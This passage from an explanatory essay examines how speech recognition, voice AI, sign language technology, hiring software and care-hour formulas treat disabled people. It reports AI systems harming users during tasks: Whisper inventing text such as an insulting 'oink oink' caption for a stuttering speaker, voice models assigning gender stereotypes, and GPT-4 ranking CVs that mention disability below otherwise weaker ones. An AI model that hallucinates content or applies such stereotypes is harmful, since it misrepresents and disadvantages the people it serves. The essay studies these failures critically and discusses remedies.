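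Whisper also sometimes invented text. The older version did this in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. The newer version reduced these rates to 2.9% and 0.9%, but invented text was still about three times as common in stuttered clips. When one speaker repeated a sound in "earth", the newer version wrote "oink oink oink oink oink oink". Word error rate counts that as a few wrong words, but it is also an insult that the speaker's colleagues could see in captions.

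Whether "so just" is an improvement depends on what the speaker wants. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, asked four people who stutter about different uses of speech recognition. They often wanted the stutter removed from text messages and smart speaker commands, where only the content mattered. They saw more value in keeping it when talking to people who didn't know them. One thought that captions marking a stutter would help listeners know when the speaker had moved on to the next word. Another, whose stutter was taken for incompetence in a job interview, wished she had an accurate record to defend herself with. Four people are too few to show how common these preferences are, but their answers show that the same person may want different transcripts on different occasions.

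Some developers want to remove the stutter from a speaker's voice. *Steamroller* (2026) describes a system that transcribes stuttered speech, has several AI agents repair the text, and reads it out fluently in real time. People who tried it were satisfied. Tang and colleagues, in *Cripping AI*, object to systems built around fluency because such systems treat stuttering as a fault to correct when it can be a valid way of communicating. Someone who stutters might agree and still want the fluent voice for a call to the bank. The objection is much stronger when software removes the stutter by default and the speaker cannot turn this off.

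Engineers could fairly easily offer a choice between fluent and verbatim transcripts if the training data recorded the stutter. Tang, Li and Wu propose a notation that puts repeated sounds in brackets, so that "prepare" with three extra sounds at the start becomes "[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare", where "/s" marks a sound repetition. Deleting the brackets and their contents gives a fluent transcript, and deleting only the symbols gives a verbatim one. This is also a technical fix, but developers who measured success only against the semantic reference would have had no reason to make it.

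### Who labels, records and controls the speech

Someone has to label the stutters in recorded speech, and fluent listeners are not very good at it. Sridhar and Wu used podcast clips from Sep-28k, a public collection labelled by trained annotators, apparently none of whom stuttered. Sridhar changed the labels on more than a quarter of the clips he sampled. The original annotators had often marked a thoughtful "ummm" as a stutter. Sridhar listened for a strained voice or a change in breathing, and compared a block to a jammed door that a person has to bump into again and again.

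People who stutter don't always agree on labels either. In one clip, Sridhar heard a slight block where Wu heard only a repeated sound. One speaker said that what sounded like repetition in her recording was how her blocks came out, which nobody else could have known. Lived experience corrected many labels but didn't always settle which one was right. Wu suggested that several people review a transcript in turn, each building on the last, instead of taking a majority vote. Reviewers also need to listen to the silences, because a block can be silent and some annotation software directs attention only to segments where it has detected speech.

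Volunteers can make an entire dataset themselves. StammerTalk is an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, with no formal budget, paid full-time staff or legal status. In December 2022 its organisers, frustrated by poor speech recognition, decided to collect their own recordings, which took over a year. According to *Our Collective Voices*, their dataset was the first of stuttered Mandarin, with 50 hours of conversation and voice commands from 72 people, and developers can use it to reduce recognisers' bias towards fluent speech. Members told Li and Wu that they took part mainly to help the community and meet others who stutter, and many enjoyed talking about stuttering with someone who understood it. They also described gaining confidence and closer friendships, benefits that a company buying recordings would be unlikely to provide.

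The work was still unpaid, and it made up for a failure in products that other people sell. Listening to recordings of their own stutter can also upset people. Condado did even more of the work himself: he wrote the sentences, recorded them, trained the model and built the app. He and Lobo have published instructions for others to do the same. But a person who tires quickly when speaking may not manage three hours of recordings, and many people could not afford the computer. A company that sells speech recognition could reasonably pay for the recordings and the computer.

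People may later use the recordings in ways the speakers never imagined. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026) describes using the StammerTalk recordings to generate synthetic stuttered speech and train newer recognisers on it. More training data could help people who stutter, but this reuse makes it harder for a volunteer to find out what her voice has contributed to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Govern With, Not For*, interviewed eight advocates and surveyed 149 people who stutter in China and the United States. In both countries, participants preferred uses that directly benefited people who stutter to commercial or unclear ones. They also wanted regular updates on how developers were using their data, rather than being asked for consent only once. An organisation like StammerTalk would struggle to provide these updates without money or staff. The researchers recruited through stuttering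 organisations, so people who avoid such groups, perhaps because they hide their stutter, may be more cautious still.

### Phone menus, meetings and voice assistants

Tang and colleagues point out that speech systems tend to cut off people whose stutter involves frequent blocks, while people who repeat sounds are more likely to see invented text in their captions. A voice assistant has to estimate when a speaker has finished, and a silent block in the middle of a command sounds much like the end, so the assistant may stop listening. A test on finished recordings can miss this problem entirely because the recording contains the whole sentence.

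Developers could let users set a longer wait. With Condado's app, he presses a button when he starts speaking and again when he stops, so the app doesn't have to detect whether he has finished. This costs almost nothing and works however long he pauses.

Phone menus are less forgiving than people. If each word has an independent 12% chance of coming out wrong, roughly the rate for Condado's model, the chance of getting all six words of a command right is less than half:

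0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.46

Errors tend to cluster, and a menu may need only one of the six words, so the real figure could be better. But a menu that can't guess a missing word from context, as a friend could, will ask the caller to repeat the command. Li and colleagues cite research linking such failures to greater self-consciousness and lower self-esteem among people who stutter. Organisations can avoid the problem by letting callers press a key or speak to a person, but few rules push them to check whether their software works for everyone. UC Santa Cruz's *Workshop aims to create speech AI for all* (2025) notes that no law required speech AI to work equally well for different speakers before government sites could use it.

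Accurate captions may help colleagues in a meeting follow someone who stutters, but they can't make an impatient colleague wait. Tang and colleagues report that people who stutter often value disfluency as a way to build trust and empathy with listeners. Many want the option of verbatim captions so that stuttering becomes more normal to those who read them. It is unclear whether this would work, since some colleagues might just find the captions harder to read.

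### What a voice gives away

Newer voice systems often process sound directly instead of transcribing it first. This makes them faster and preserves emphasis and intonation, but it also lets the model respond to who seems to be speaking. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models available in November 2025. It used 1,370 recordings, matched so that a man and a woman said the same words with a similar accent. A model heard a recording and had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

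The researchers counted how often each model's choices followed gender stereotypes and summarised the counts as a log odds ratio:

LOR = log [(M→m × F→f) / (F→m × M→f)]

Here M→m is the number of times the model gave a male speaker the stereotypically male term, F→m the number of times it gave that term to a female speaker, and so on. A score of zero means the speaker's gender made no difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias, scoring 0.63 for occupations, which means the odds of getting the stereotypically male occupation were about 1.9 times as high for men as for women. When the model received the same words as text, with a typically male or female name attached, the score was 0.23, meaning the odds were about 1.3 times as high.

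Voice increased the bias in most of the models, though three of the eight showed no significant bias from voice. Models that were better at detecting a speaker's gender tended to be more biased. The text version of the comparison used names to signal gender, but people don't normally attach their names to what they type. Switching from anonymous typing to voice might therefore make more difference than these figures suggest.

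The researchers also surveyed 1,000 Americans. A third said they would use chatbots more if they could speak to them, but 44% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred traits such as their gender or ethnicity and used them to shape its answers. Strong concern was about five times as common among people who had never used a chatbot as among daily users. Adding voice might therefore deter some of the people it is meant to attract.

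Holtermann and colleagues did not test disabled speakers' voices, so their results are not evidence of disability discrimination. But people with dysarthria can often choose whether to disclose it when they type to a model, and usually can't when they speak to it. If the model can detect gender from a voice and respond with stereotypes about women, it might also detect dysarthria and respond with stereotypes about disabled people. Researchers could test this with the same method, using matched recordings of people with and without dysarthria.

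As an experimental remedy, the researchers lowered the pitch of high voices, and the models then described them much as they described naturally low ones. Making a woman sound more like a man so that software treats her fairly has the same drawback as making a person who stutters sound fluent. When a model does not need to hear the voice, a developer could instead give it only a transcript, although the transcript would have to be accurate.

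### Translating a signed language

In the 1960s the linguist William Stokoe showed that American Sign Language (ASL) has its own structure and vocabulary. People had long dismissed sign languages as crude substitutes for speech. Many Deaf people regard themselves as a linguistic and cultural minority, so what they want from technology may have little to do with repairing hearing.

A program that recognises every hand sign correctly can still miss much of a signed sentence. In ASL, the signs for "you", "like" and "coffee" ask whether you like coffee if the signer raises her eyebrows, and say that you don't if she shakes her head. A program that recognises only hand signs would give the same three words in both cases. Signers also use space for grammar. The direction in which someone moves the ASL sign for "help", for example, can show who is helping whom. Collecting more examples of each hand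 sign would not supply this missing information.

Engineers could film the face and body as well as the hands, and train models on whole conversations. But Tang and colleagues cite a review that found sign language systems often relied on labels that reduce signs to simple word-like tokens. If the labels omit eyebrow movements, training does little to teach a model what those movements mean, even when the video shows them.

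Much of the data also comes from interpreters, who are often hearing people with a sign language as their second language. Television interpreters have to keep up with a speaker and may follow the grammar of the spoken language. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% said they could fully understand television interpreting. A model trained on such interpreting could match it perfectly and still produce signing that most of its intended users can't fully understand. Models trained on autism diagnoses have a similar problem, because they can reproduce their labels without being right.

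The interpreters are not always at fault, and their recordings are useful because they come with a spoken version of the same content. Developers could use these recordings for early training if they also trained and tested their models on signing by Deaf people. They would still have to decide whose signing to include. Sign languages vary between regions and communities, and Deaf people disagree about which forms are legitimate. Some signers borrow from systems that teachers invented to represent English word for word, while others reject these systems as ableist. Deaf people who make online videos may combine several varieties of signing with captions, pictures and mouthed words, and invent signs for new brands. A system that accepted only one standard form would not work for many of them.

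The Deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder asks whether these technologies are meant for deaf people, the hearing people they talk to, or interpreters. She also warns against relying on user feedback to judge signing avatars, the animated figures that turn text into signs. Deaf people have spent their lives coping with poor interpreters, and may see an avatar's signing as "another signing style they'll have to put up with". A high satisfaction score could therefore reflect only low expectations. It would be better to test whether Deaf viewers understood what the avatar told them, and to have Deaf linguists examine its signing.

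Tang and colleagues, who report these objections, say none of them is deaf or a signer. They point to Deaf-led work on British Sign Language as a better model, and suggest building sign language dictionaries, tools for linguists and programs that teach hearing people to sign. These projects would treat sign languages as worth developing for their own sake, whereas translation tends to treat them as something to convert into speech. But a Deaf patient who arrives at a hospital at night, when no interpreter is available, may want translation more than a dictionary. Deaf-led work could still include translation, but Deaf people would decide when it is good enough and whether a hospital may use it in place of an interpreter.

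### The signing glove

The best-known sign language invention is a glove that senses the shape of the hand and turns it into English letters or words. Such gloves don't capture the face and body, so they cannot translate ASL, although inventors have often promoted them as translators. Deaf people have objected to the gloves because of this limitation.

The glove is also a good example of what Liz Jackson calls a disability dongle, an invention like the stair-climbing wheelchair. It is designed as if a conversation fails because the Deaf person isn't speaking, so she has to wear the equipment and the hearing person doesn't have to learn anything. The glove doesn't translate the hearing person's replies, so they would still need an interpreter, captions or a pen. If it can only spell out English, she could type the same words on her phone and keep her hands free to sign. On Martha's Vineyard,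 an American island known for a time when everyone could sign, people who couldn't were the ones who seemed disabled.

Better sensors would not resolve most of these complaints. A glove that recognised every handshape would still miss the grammar conveyed by facial expressions and require the Deaf person to adapt. A camera system that handled faces and whole sentences would be a much more serious attempt at translation, but its makers would still need to find out whether Deaf people wanted it and what they would use it for.

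In judging whether a device is a dongle, it matters more whether its intended users asked for it and whether it works for them than whether it changes the disabled person's side of a conversation. Condado's app might seem to fit the description of a dongle, since it turns his speech into a voice that strangers find easier to understand and does nothing about their impatience. But he had wanted it for two decades, he decides when to use it, and it conveys his own sentences to people who would otherwise have given up on him.

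A related criticism is that developers can use disabled people as an "assistive pretext", citing benefits to them to justify technology that mainly serves someone else. Bennett and Keyes made a similar point about cameras that help blind people and can also help the police. A company that advertised its gloves as a service to Deaf people but sold them mostly to video game makers would be an example. If the developers would continue unchanged after Deaf people told them they didn't want the product, Deaf people were probably not the reason for the work.

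## Hiring software that screens out disabled applicants

Some employers use software to transcribe recorded job interviews and score the transcripts. Condado can correct his app's mistakes, but a job applicant rarely sees her transcript and may not know that software scored her. More than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Applicants have brought few lawsuits over these tools, perhaps because many don't know when an employer is using one.

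### Unfair scores and unusable tests

Software can exclude an applicant before anyone at the company has looked at her application. A CV filter rates how well the application matches the job description. The American company Workday sells one called Candidate Skills Match, which rates an applicant's skills as a strong, good, fair or low match, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. A disabled person can usually submit a CV, but a filter may give her a low score for something that has little to do with the job, such as a year away from work for medical treatment.

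A blind applicant may also be unable to take part in a timed test or a game. Suppose a test allows 20 minutes for 20 questions, and she needs a minute and a half for each because her screen reader reads it aloud. She gets through 13 questions, answers them all correctly and scores 65%. The software has counted accurately, but her score mostly reflects how long she spent listening. Ten more minutes would let her finish. If the test were a game in which applicants click on coloured shapes, neither extra time nor adjusting the scores would help her. The employer would have to test the same ability another way, or not test it at all.

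In a recorded interview, an applicant may be unable to hear the questions, or the software may misjudge her answers. HireVue, an American company that runs such interviews, used to analyse applicants' faces as well, and said that facial movements could account for 29% of a person's score. The legal analysis *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, by Reuben Binns and Reuben Kirkham, points out that some disabled people can't make the facial movements that successful candidates typically make, even with extra time. HireVue stopped analysing faces after an outside audit. This protected people with facial paralysis more reliably than collecting pictures of them would have, without anyone having to measure an error rate.

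### A Deaf applicant at Intuit

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit on behalf of a Deaf Pawnee woman whom they call D.K. The complaint went to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). D.K. speaks English with a deaf accent and also uses American Sign Language. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, received a bonus each season, and spent the last three supporting a team of about 400 tax advisers. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, and Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview.

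D.K. had already warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She knew that some of the spoken instructions and questions had no subtitles, so she asked for a trained person to caption the interview. Her lawyers say Intuit did not provide one and then rejected her. She received feedback on her communication style and how concisely she answered, including advice to "practice active listening".

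Her lawyers say that she could not follow all of the interview. They also say that HireVue's software was likely to mistranscribe her answers and therefore underrate them, because speech recognition does badly with deaf speakers. Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue's chief executive said that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in this interview.

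If HireVue is right about that, the complaint about the score fails. D.K.'s lawyers were careful on this point, describing what the software can do and its likely effect without producing a score. The complaint about captions does not depend on AI. A person watching the recording could also have marked D.K. down for a poor answer to a question she hadn't been able to hear. Subtitles would not have required better speech recognition either, since whoever recorded the questions presumably knew what they were.

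Speech recognition did cause D.K. problems earlier, in her first year at Intuit. Software that checked whether staff were following their phone scripts gave her low marks, and she and her manager worked out that it was not recognizing her speech correctly. Supervisors told her they could do nothing about the measurement, and moved her from phone calls to written chat. Her overall scores were good after that, but she had lost a part of the job that customers said she did well. Intuit could have kept her on the phone and ignored the faulty score.

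### What an employer owes to one person

A parity test measures whether disabled applicants as a group do as well as others. Disability law also covers how an employer treats each applicant. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a disabled individual, and employers who use such criteria must show that the job requires them. Employers must also give tests in a way that measures an applicant's abilities instead of her impairment, and provide reasonable accommodation. D.K. could therefore win without statistics about Deaf applicants, and Intuit could not defend itself by showing that disabled applicants were, on average, promoted as often as everyone else.

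British law has a similar duty to make reasonable adjustments, which Binns and Kirkham set out in two steps. First, the disabled person must show that a rule, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts her at a substantial disadvantage. The employer must then take all reasonable steps to remove that disadvantage. Courts set quite a demanding standard for what is reasonable. They have required expensive adjustments, and an adjustment may be reasonable even if it has only some prospect of working. But the employer chooses the adjustment, and courts have accepted some that the employee didn't want, such as a move to another job.

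British equality law also lets employers treat disabled people more favourably than others. An employer who raised every woman's test score by five points would normally be discriminating against men, but one who raised the scores of applicants with speech impairments would not be discriminating against applicants without them. Binns and Kirkham expect that the law will often require something similar. Fairness researchers often avoid methods that treat groups differently because they fear these are illegal, but they have less reason to worry in Britain when the group is disabled people.

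Raising the scores of all applicants with a disability by the same amount can still fall short of what the law requires. Suppose interview software underrates applicants with speech impairments by 20 points on average, taking nothing off some people's scores and 40 points off others'. Adding 20 points to all their scores would close the gap between the averages, but an applicant who had lost 40 points would still be 20 short, and one who had lost none would be 20 ahead. If the employer let people type their answers, nobody would have to estimate how many points the speech recognition had taken off each person's score.

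A weakness of the British duty is that employers don't have to act until they know, or ought to know, that an applicant is disabled. Organisations that serve the public have to anticipate disabled customers they have never met, but an employer can often leave an inaccessible interview in place until an applicant asks for a change. A separate rule, against practices that put disabled people at a disadvantage as a group, may apply sooner. If the employer refuses the request, the applicant has to sue. Binns and Kirkham think this is why the law achieves much less in practice than it promises.

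### The disclosure dilemma

D.K. knew how to request captions because she already worked at Intuit. The email inviting her to the interview gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. She didn't ask to skip the HireVue interview, because she was afraid asking would hurt her chances.

Other applicants have the same fear, and the experiment with cover letters showed that they have good reason to. To get an adjustment, they have to disclose a disability to the people deciding whether to hire them. Auditors need the same information from many applicants, most of whom would get nothing in return. Some companies that sell hiring software test it for bias. However, a 2020 study that Binns and Kirkham quote found that the companies' published examples covered gender, ethnicity and age, but not disability.

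Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the European Union, data about disability is "special category" data, which organisations may process only on certain grounds. Binns and Kirkham doubt that employers can rely on consent, because it must be freely given and someone who wants a job is not in a good position to refuse. They find that other grounds, including research and the promotion of equality, would generally let an employer audit a model for bias by comparing the scores of applicants with and without speech impairments, and then retrain the model.

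Data protection law is much stricter when software uses disability to make a decision about a particular person with no human involved. To have its software automatically add points for anyone with a speech impairment, an employer would need explicit consent, which is doubtful for the reason just given, or one of a short list of public interest grounds. The British ground for promoting equality doesn't cover decisions about individuals. There may then be no lawful way to use the software, because correcting the scores may break data protection law and leaving them alone may be discrimination under equality law.

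Binns and Kirkham, writing in 2021, partly welcome this because it might stop companies from relying on superficial corrections, but they think it would be a shame to lose adjustments that disabled people would find useful. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the rules on automated decisions in general but kept tighter ones for decisions based on special category data, so the conflict remains.

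An employer can avoid part of the problem by asking for less information. If every question has subtitles and every applicant may choose between speaking and typing, a Deaf applicant doesn't have to tell anyone that she is Deaf. Some people will still need an individual adjustment, and a human recruiter can arrange it without facing the restrictions that apply to fully automated decisions.

Auditing is harder when applicants don't disclose their disabilities. A disability organisation could recruit volunteers to take the test, keep their medical details to itself and give the employer only the totals. British law makes some allowance for non-profit groups that support people with a particular condition. Such an audit would show whether blind people can finish the test and how it scores them, although the volunteers might be more confident with technology than the blind people who apply for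 the job.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

People who never mention a disability may also be at a disadvantage, if software picks up signs of it in their work history. Applicants make this argument in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in San Francisco. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The main steps so far are these:

| Date | Event | Effect on disability claims |
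|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Derek Mobley sues Workday | He claims discrimination by race, age and disability |
| 12 July 2024 | Judge Rita Lin rules that Workday may be liable as an agent of employers | Mobley's disability claim goes ahead |
| 16 May 2025 | Lin preliminarily certifies a nationwide collective action | None; it covers age only |
| 6 March 2026 | Lin dismisses Jill Hughes's disability claim, with permission to amend it | Hughes adds allegations about medical leave and career gaps |
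| 22 June 2026 | Lin lets the amended claim proceed | Hughes can try to prove it |
| 14 September 2026 | The applicants ask to proceed as a class action | The proposed classes include disability |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks Lin to break up the age collective | Undecided; hearing on 9 March 2027 |

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the allegations summarised in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Many of the jobs required a personality test or other assessment, and he says people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these.

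A hundred rejections may sound like proof that something was wrong. The applicants' lawyers say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, figures that Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. That is roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had an independent chance of 7.6%, the probability of 100 rejections would have been tiny:

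0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

If each application had a 3% chance of success, the chance of a hundred straight rejections would have been about 5%, and someone rejected by a hundred employers is much more likely to sue than someone with a job. The number of rejections is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the cause was Mobley's disability, his race, his age, the jobs he chose or the competition. The quick rejection suggests automation, but it doesn't show whether Workday's AI made the decision or the employer had set a simple rule, such as requiring a certain licence.

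Workday argued that it only sells software and that anti-discrimination law applies to employers. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Judge Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and under Workday's argument the vendor would not be liable either. Lin also saw no reason to treat a program differently from a person doing the same work.

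The judge limited Workday's potential liability to what its own AI does, a limit Strydom explains with the judge's example of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the employer is responsible and the spreadsheet's maker is not. In the same way, Workday is not liable if an employer sets its software to reject applicants by the employer's own criteria.

The collective action covers only applicants aged 40 and over, because the age discrimination statute has its own procedure for people to join a shared case. More than 15,000 have joined. A 30-year-old with cancer can't, and will benefit only if the court certifies a class for disability. Even for age, the 2025 ruling was provisional. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as low, and Davis Wright Tremaine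 (2025), a law firm, explains that courts review a collective much more closely once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday has now asked for that closer review, arguing that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

### Gaps in a CV

Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, has survived cancer and has asthma. Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 because the applicants had alleged no facts about how Workday's software could discriminate against someone with a physical disability. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing agrees in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, where she doubts that a screening tool could tell that an applicant has cancer or asthma.

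The amended claim avoids this objection. HR Dive (2026) reports that the applicants now say the software uses interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, all of which are more common among people who have been seriously ill. A program can use these proxies, or stand-ins for disability, without identifying anyone's illness.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have recently been seriously ill. Fifteen of them (30%) have a career gap of more than six months, and so do 95 of the other 950 (10%). A filter that rejects everyone with such a gap turns away 110 people, of whom only 14% have been ill. Gaps would be a very poor way to detect illness, as Bussing suspects, but the filter still rejects applicants who have been ill at three times the rate of the others.

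Workday replies that its technology looks only at job qualifications and is not trained to identify protected characteristics such as disability. Both statements could be true of the filter in this example, since recent experience is a qualification. But recent experience can be a useful signal for most applicants and still be misleading for some disabled ones. Binns and Kirkham describe a similar problem in lending. Some lenders have found that applicants who use capital letters correctly are more likely to repay, but this may not be so for people with dyslexia.

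Engineers could remove career gaps from the model, though it might infer them from an applicant's total years of experience. Removing that too would discard information some employers have good reason to want. A narrower change would be to test directly whether applicants can do the work, and stop counting gaps against those who can. In Britain, someone rejected over time off for cancer might also use the rule against unfavourable treatment arising from a disability, which doesn't require a comparison with anyone else. But the employer must have known about the disability, or had reason to know, and a filter may reject applicants before anyone at the company sees their applications.

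In her June 2026 order, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the new allegations went beyond the changes she had permitted. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the ruling on Hughes concerned the scope of that permission. Lin did not find that Workday's software uses medical leave or has rejected anyone because of it.

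Evidence on either point may be hard to get. Lin's court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, which sits in separate accounts that Workday may not freely open. It also let Workday withhold its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because the company's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but applicants can't check this for Candidate Skills Match. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also points out that the applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Disability is likely to be even harder to analyse, since a graduation date gives some idea of a person's age but nothing so simple reveals a disability.

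American regulators may not help much either. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, citing its guidance on how hiring software can have discriminatory effects, but later deleted the guidance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on "disparate impact", the theory that a neutral practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Applicants can still use the theory in private lawsuits, and all of Mobley's remaining claims depend on it because Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

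### How a language model ranked CVs

Researchers can sometimes test a model without any data from employers. Kate Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington did this in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). They made six new versions of one team member's CV, each with an added scholarship, award, place on a panel and membership of a student organisation. These additions concerned disability in general in one version, and deafness, blindness, cerebral palsy, autism or depression in the others. For each version, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 ten times to rank it against the original for a real research job.

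The new versions had everything in the original and more, so a sensible recruiter would presumably prefer them. GPT-4 put them first in about 15 of the 60 trials, compared with about 30 expected if the extra items had made no difference. After the researchers customised GPT-4 with written instructions to avoid ableism and follow principles of disability justice, it put the new versions first 37 times.

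The results behind that average varied widely by disability. The instructed model preferred the CV that mentioned autism in three of ten trials and the one that mentioned depression in two, which was no better than before. It preferred the other four versions in 32 of 40 trials combined. A few sentences of instruction therefore removed much of the bias against some disabilities but hardly reduced it for others.

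These results came from one CV and one job, and some of the effect might have come from GPT-4 penalizing student societies and panels, whatever their subject. Adding similar items unrelated to disability to the original CV would help separate this from the effect of mentioning disability. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and companies now have much better models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. An employer could repeat the experiment on its current software in an afternoon, using CVs for the jobs it advertises, without asking any applicant to disclose anything.

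### Whether human recruiters would do better

Recruiters discriminate too, as those who received the cover letters did. A recruiter would very likely notice if she were shown ten versions of the same CV, but an employer can test software repeatedly and correct it for every future applicant. A training course for recruiters may change nothing. Software could also hide the name of a disability charity from the person who reads the CV. With about 13 applications for every offer, the realistic alternative to a filter may be a tired recruiter who spends a few seconds on each application.

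These advantages depend on somebody doing the tests and acting on the results. The software also poses a risk that individual recruiters don't. Suppose a disabled woman applies to 20 employers, and each has a separate recruiter with a 50% chance of unfairly rejecting her. The chance that all 20 do so is about one in a million. If all 20 employers use the same model with the same settings, and it has a 50% chance of unfairly rejecting her, the chance that all 20 reject her unfairly is also 50%.

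Workday's defence suggests that its customers are less alike than this. The applicants are challenging three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Of the roughly 600 employers named in the applicants' statements, 112 had enabled one. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from employers that had not, which would weaken the claim that the software was to blame. But most applicants are rejected or hear nothing, whichever employer they apply to. Comparing how often disabled applicants reached an interview with and without a feature enabled would be far more informative.

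Workday also stresses that its customers' recruiters make the decisions. This protects applicants only as far down the ranked list as the recruiters read. A recruiter who receives 400 ranked applications and reads the top 30 has used her own judgement on only 30 people. An applicant ranked 200th may have a good explanation for two years away from work, but nobody will ask for it. In Britain and the European Union, an applicant rejected by software alone can ask for a person to reconsider, if she finds out that software made the decision.

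## Care hours and support budgets set by formula

Formulas that set home care hours only score people who are disabled or need care. A disabled job applicant who suspects that hiring software marked her down can ask how non-disabled applicants fared, but someone whose care hours come from a formula has no such comparison. Seven disabled people in Arkansas said that a formula had cut their weekly hours by an average of 43%. A group fairness metric that compares disabled with non-disabled people could not have detected this, because there would have been no non-disabled people to compare them with.

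Auditors can still compare groups of disabled people, for instance by diagnosis or race, and may find faults. But these comparisons would miss a cut that halved everyone's hours, because the ratios between groups would stay the same. An error rate would not help much either, because it requires a correct number of hours to measure against, and the state and the people it assesses disagree about what that number is.

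People wrote the rules for both the Arkansas formula and a newer one planned in Australia, and software applies them to the answers from an interview. Neither formula uses machine learning. Writers on AI and disability still discuss such systems because many of the harms they fear from AI in public services can come from any calculation that nobody can see and officials can't depart from. abilityNEWS's *AI in the NDIS* (2026), an article from a newsletter for the Australian disability sector, gives the example of Robodebt, an automated scheme without AI that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. A neural network would be harder to explain than a set of rules, but people who never see the rules don't benefit from their simplicity.

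### From answers to hours in Arkansas

Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which states run partly with federal money. In Arkansas, people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home can use it to get help at home with tasks such as dressing, bathing and cooking. Until 2016, nurses assessed these people and used their own judgement to set their hours of help. The limit was 48 hours a week in the programme for elderly people and 56 in the one for younger people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit that represents poor people free of charge.

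In January 2016 the state merged the two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and stopped letting nurses decide the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved the merger on the understanding that the state would start using an "objective tool". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette describes how this tool, the Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) method, worked:

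1. An assessor asked about the person's needs and entered the answers in ArPath, a computerised assessment that the state had used since 2013 to decide who was eligible.
2. An algorithm used the answers and the person's diagnosis to put her in a "resource utilization group".
3. The group determined how many hours of care she could have. Most people got fewer than 40 a week. Those who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe or intravenous feeding, could get more.

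Sorting people into groups makes some assessment answers matter far more than others. Suppose a formula adds up points for the help someone needs, and gives 32 hours of care a week to anyone with 9 to 12 points and 40 hours to anyone with 13 to 16. A woman whose condition worsens from 9 points to 12 gets no extra hours. She then gets eight more if her score rises to 13, which could happen because an assessor ticked "a lot of help" instead of "some help" for a single task. A nurse who set the hours herself could have given the woman a few more each time.

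### Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy. His parents looked after him at home in the town of Cash, and the programme paid them for 56 hours a week. Ethel Jacobs had Alzheimer's disease, and her son, Louis Welch, used the programme to hire aides for her. Davis, in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, reports what happened when the state reassessed them in February 2016:

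| | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after | Cut | Paid help per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley Ledgerwood | 56 | 32 | 43% | From 8 hours to about 4½ |
| Ethel Jacobs | 46 | 35 | 24% | From about 6½ hours to 5 |

Their lawsuit said that both needed almost constant care. Even Ledgerwood's original 56 hours covered only a third of the week. His parents would presumably have kept looking after him, but with 24 fewer paid hours a week. Welch would have had to provide another 11 hours of care a week himself, pay someone else to do it, or leave his mother alone for that time.

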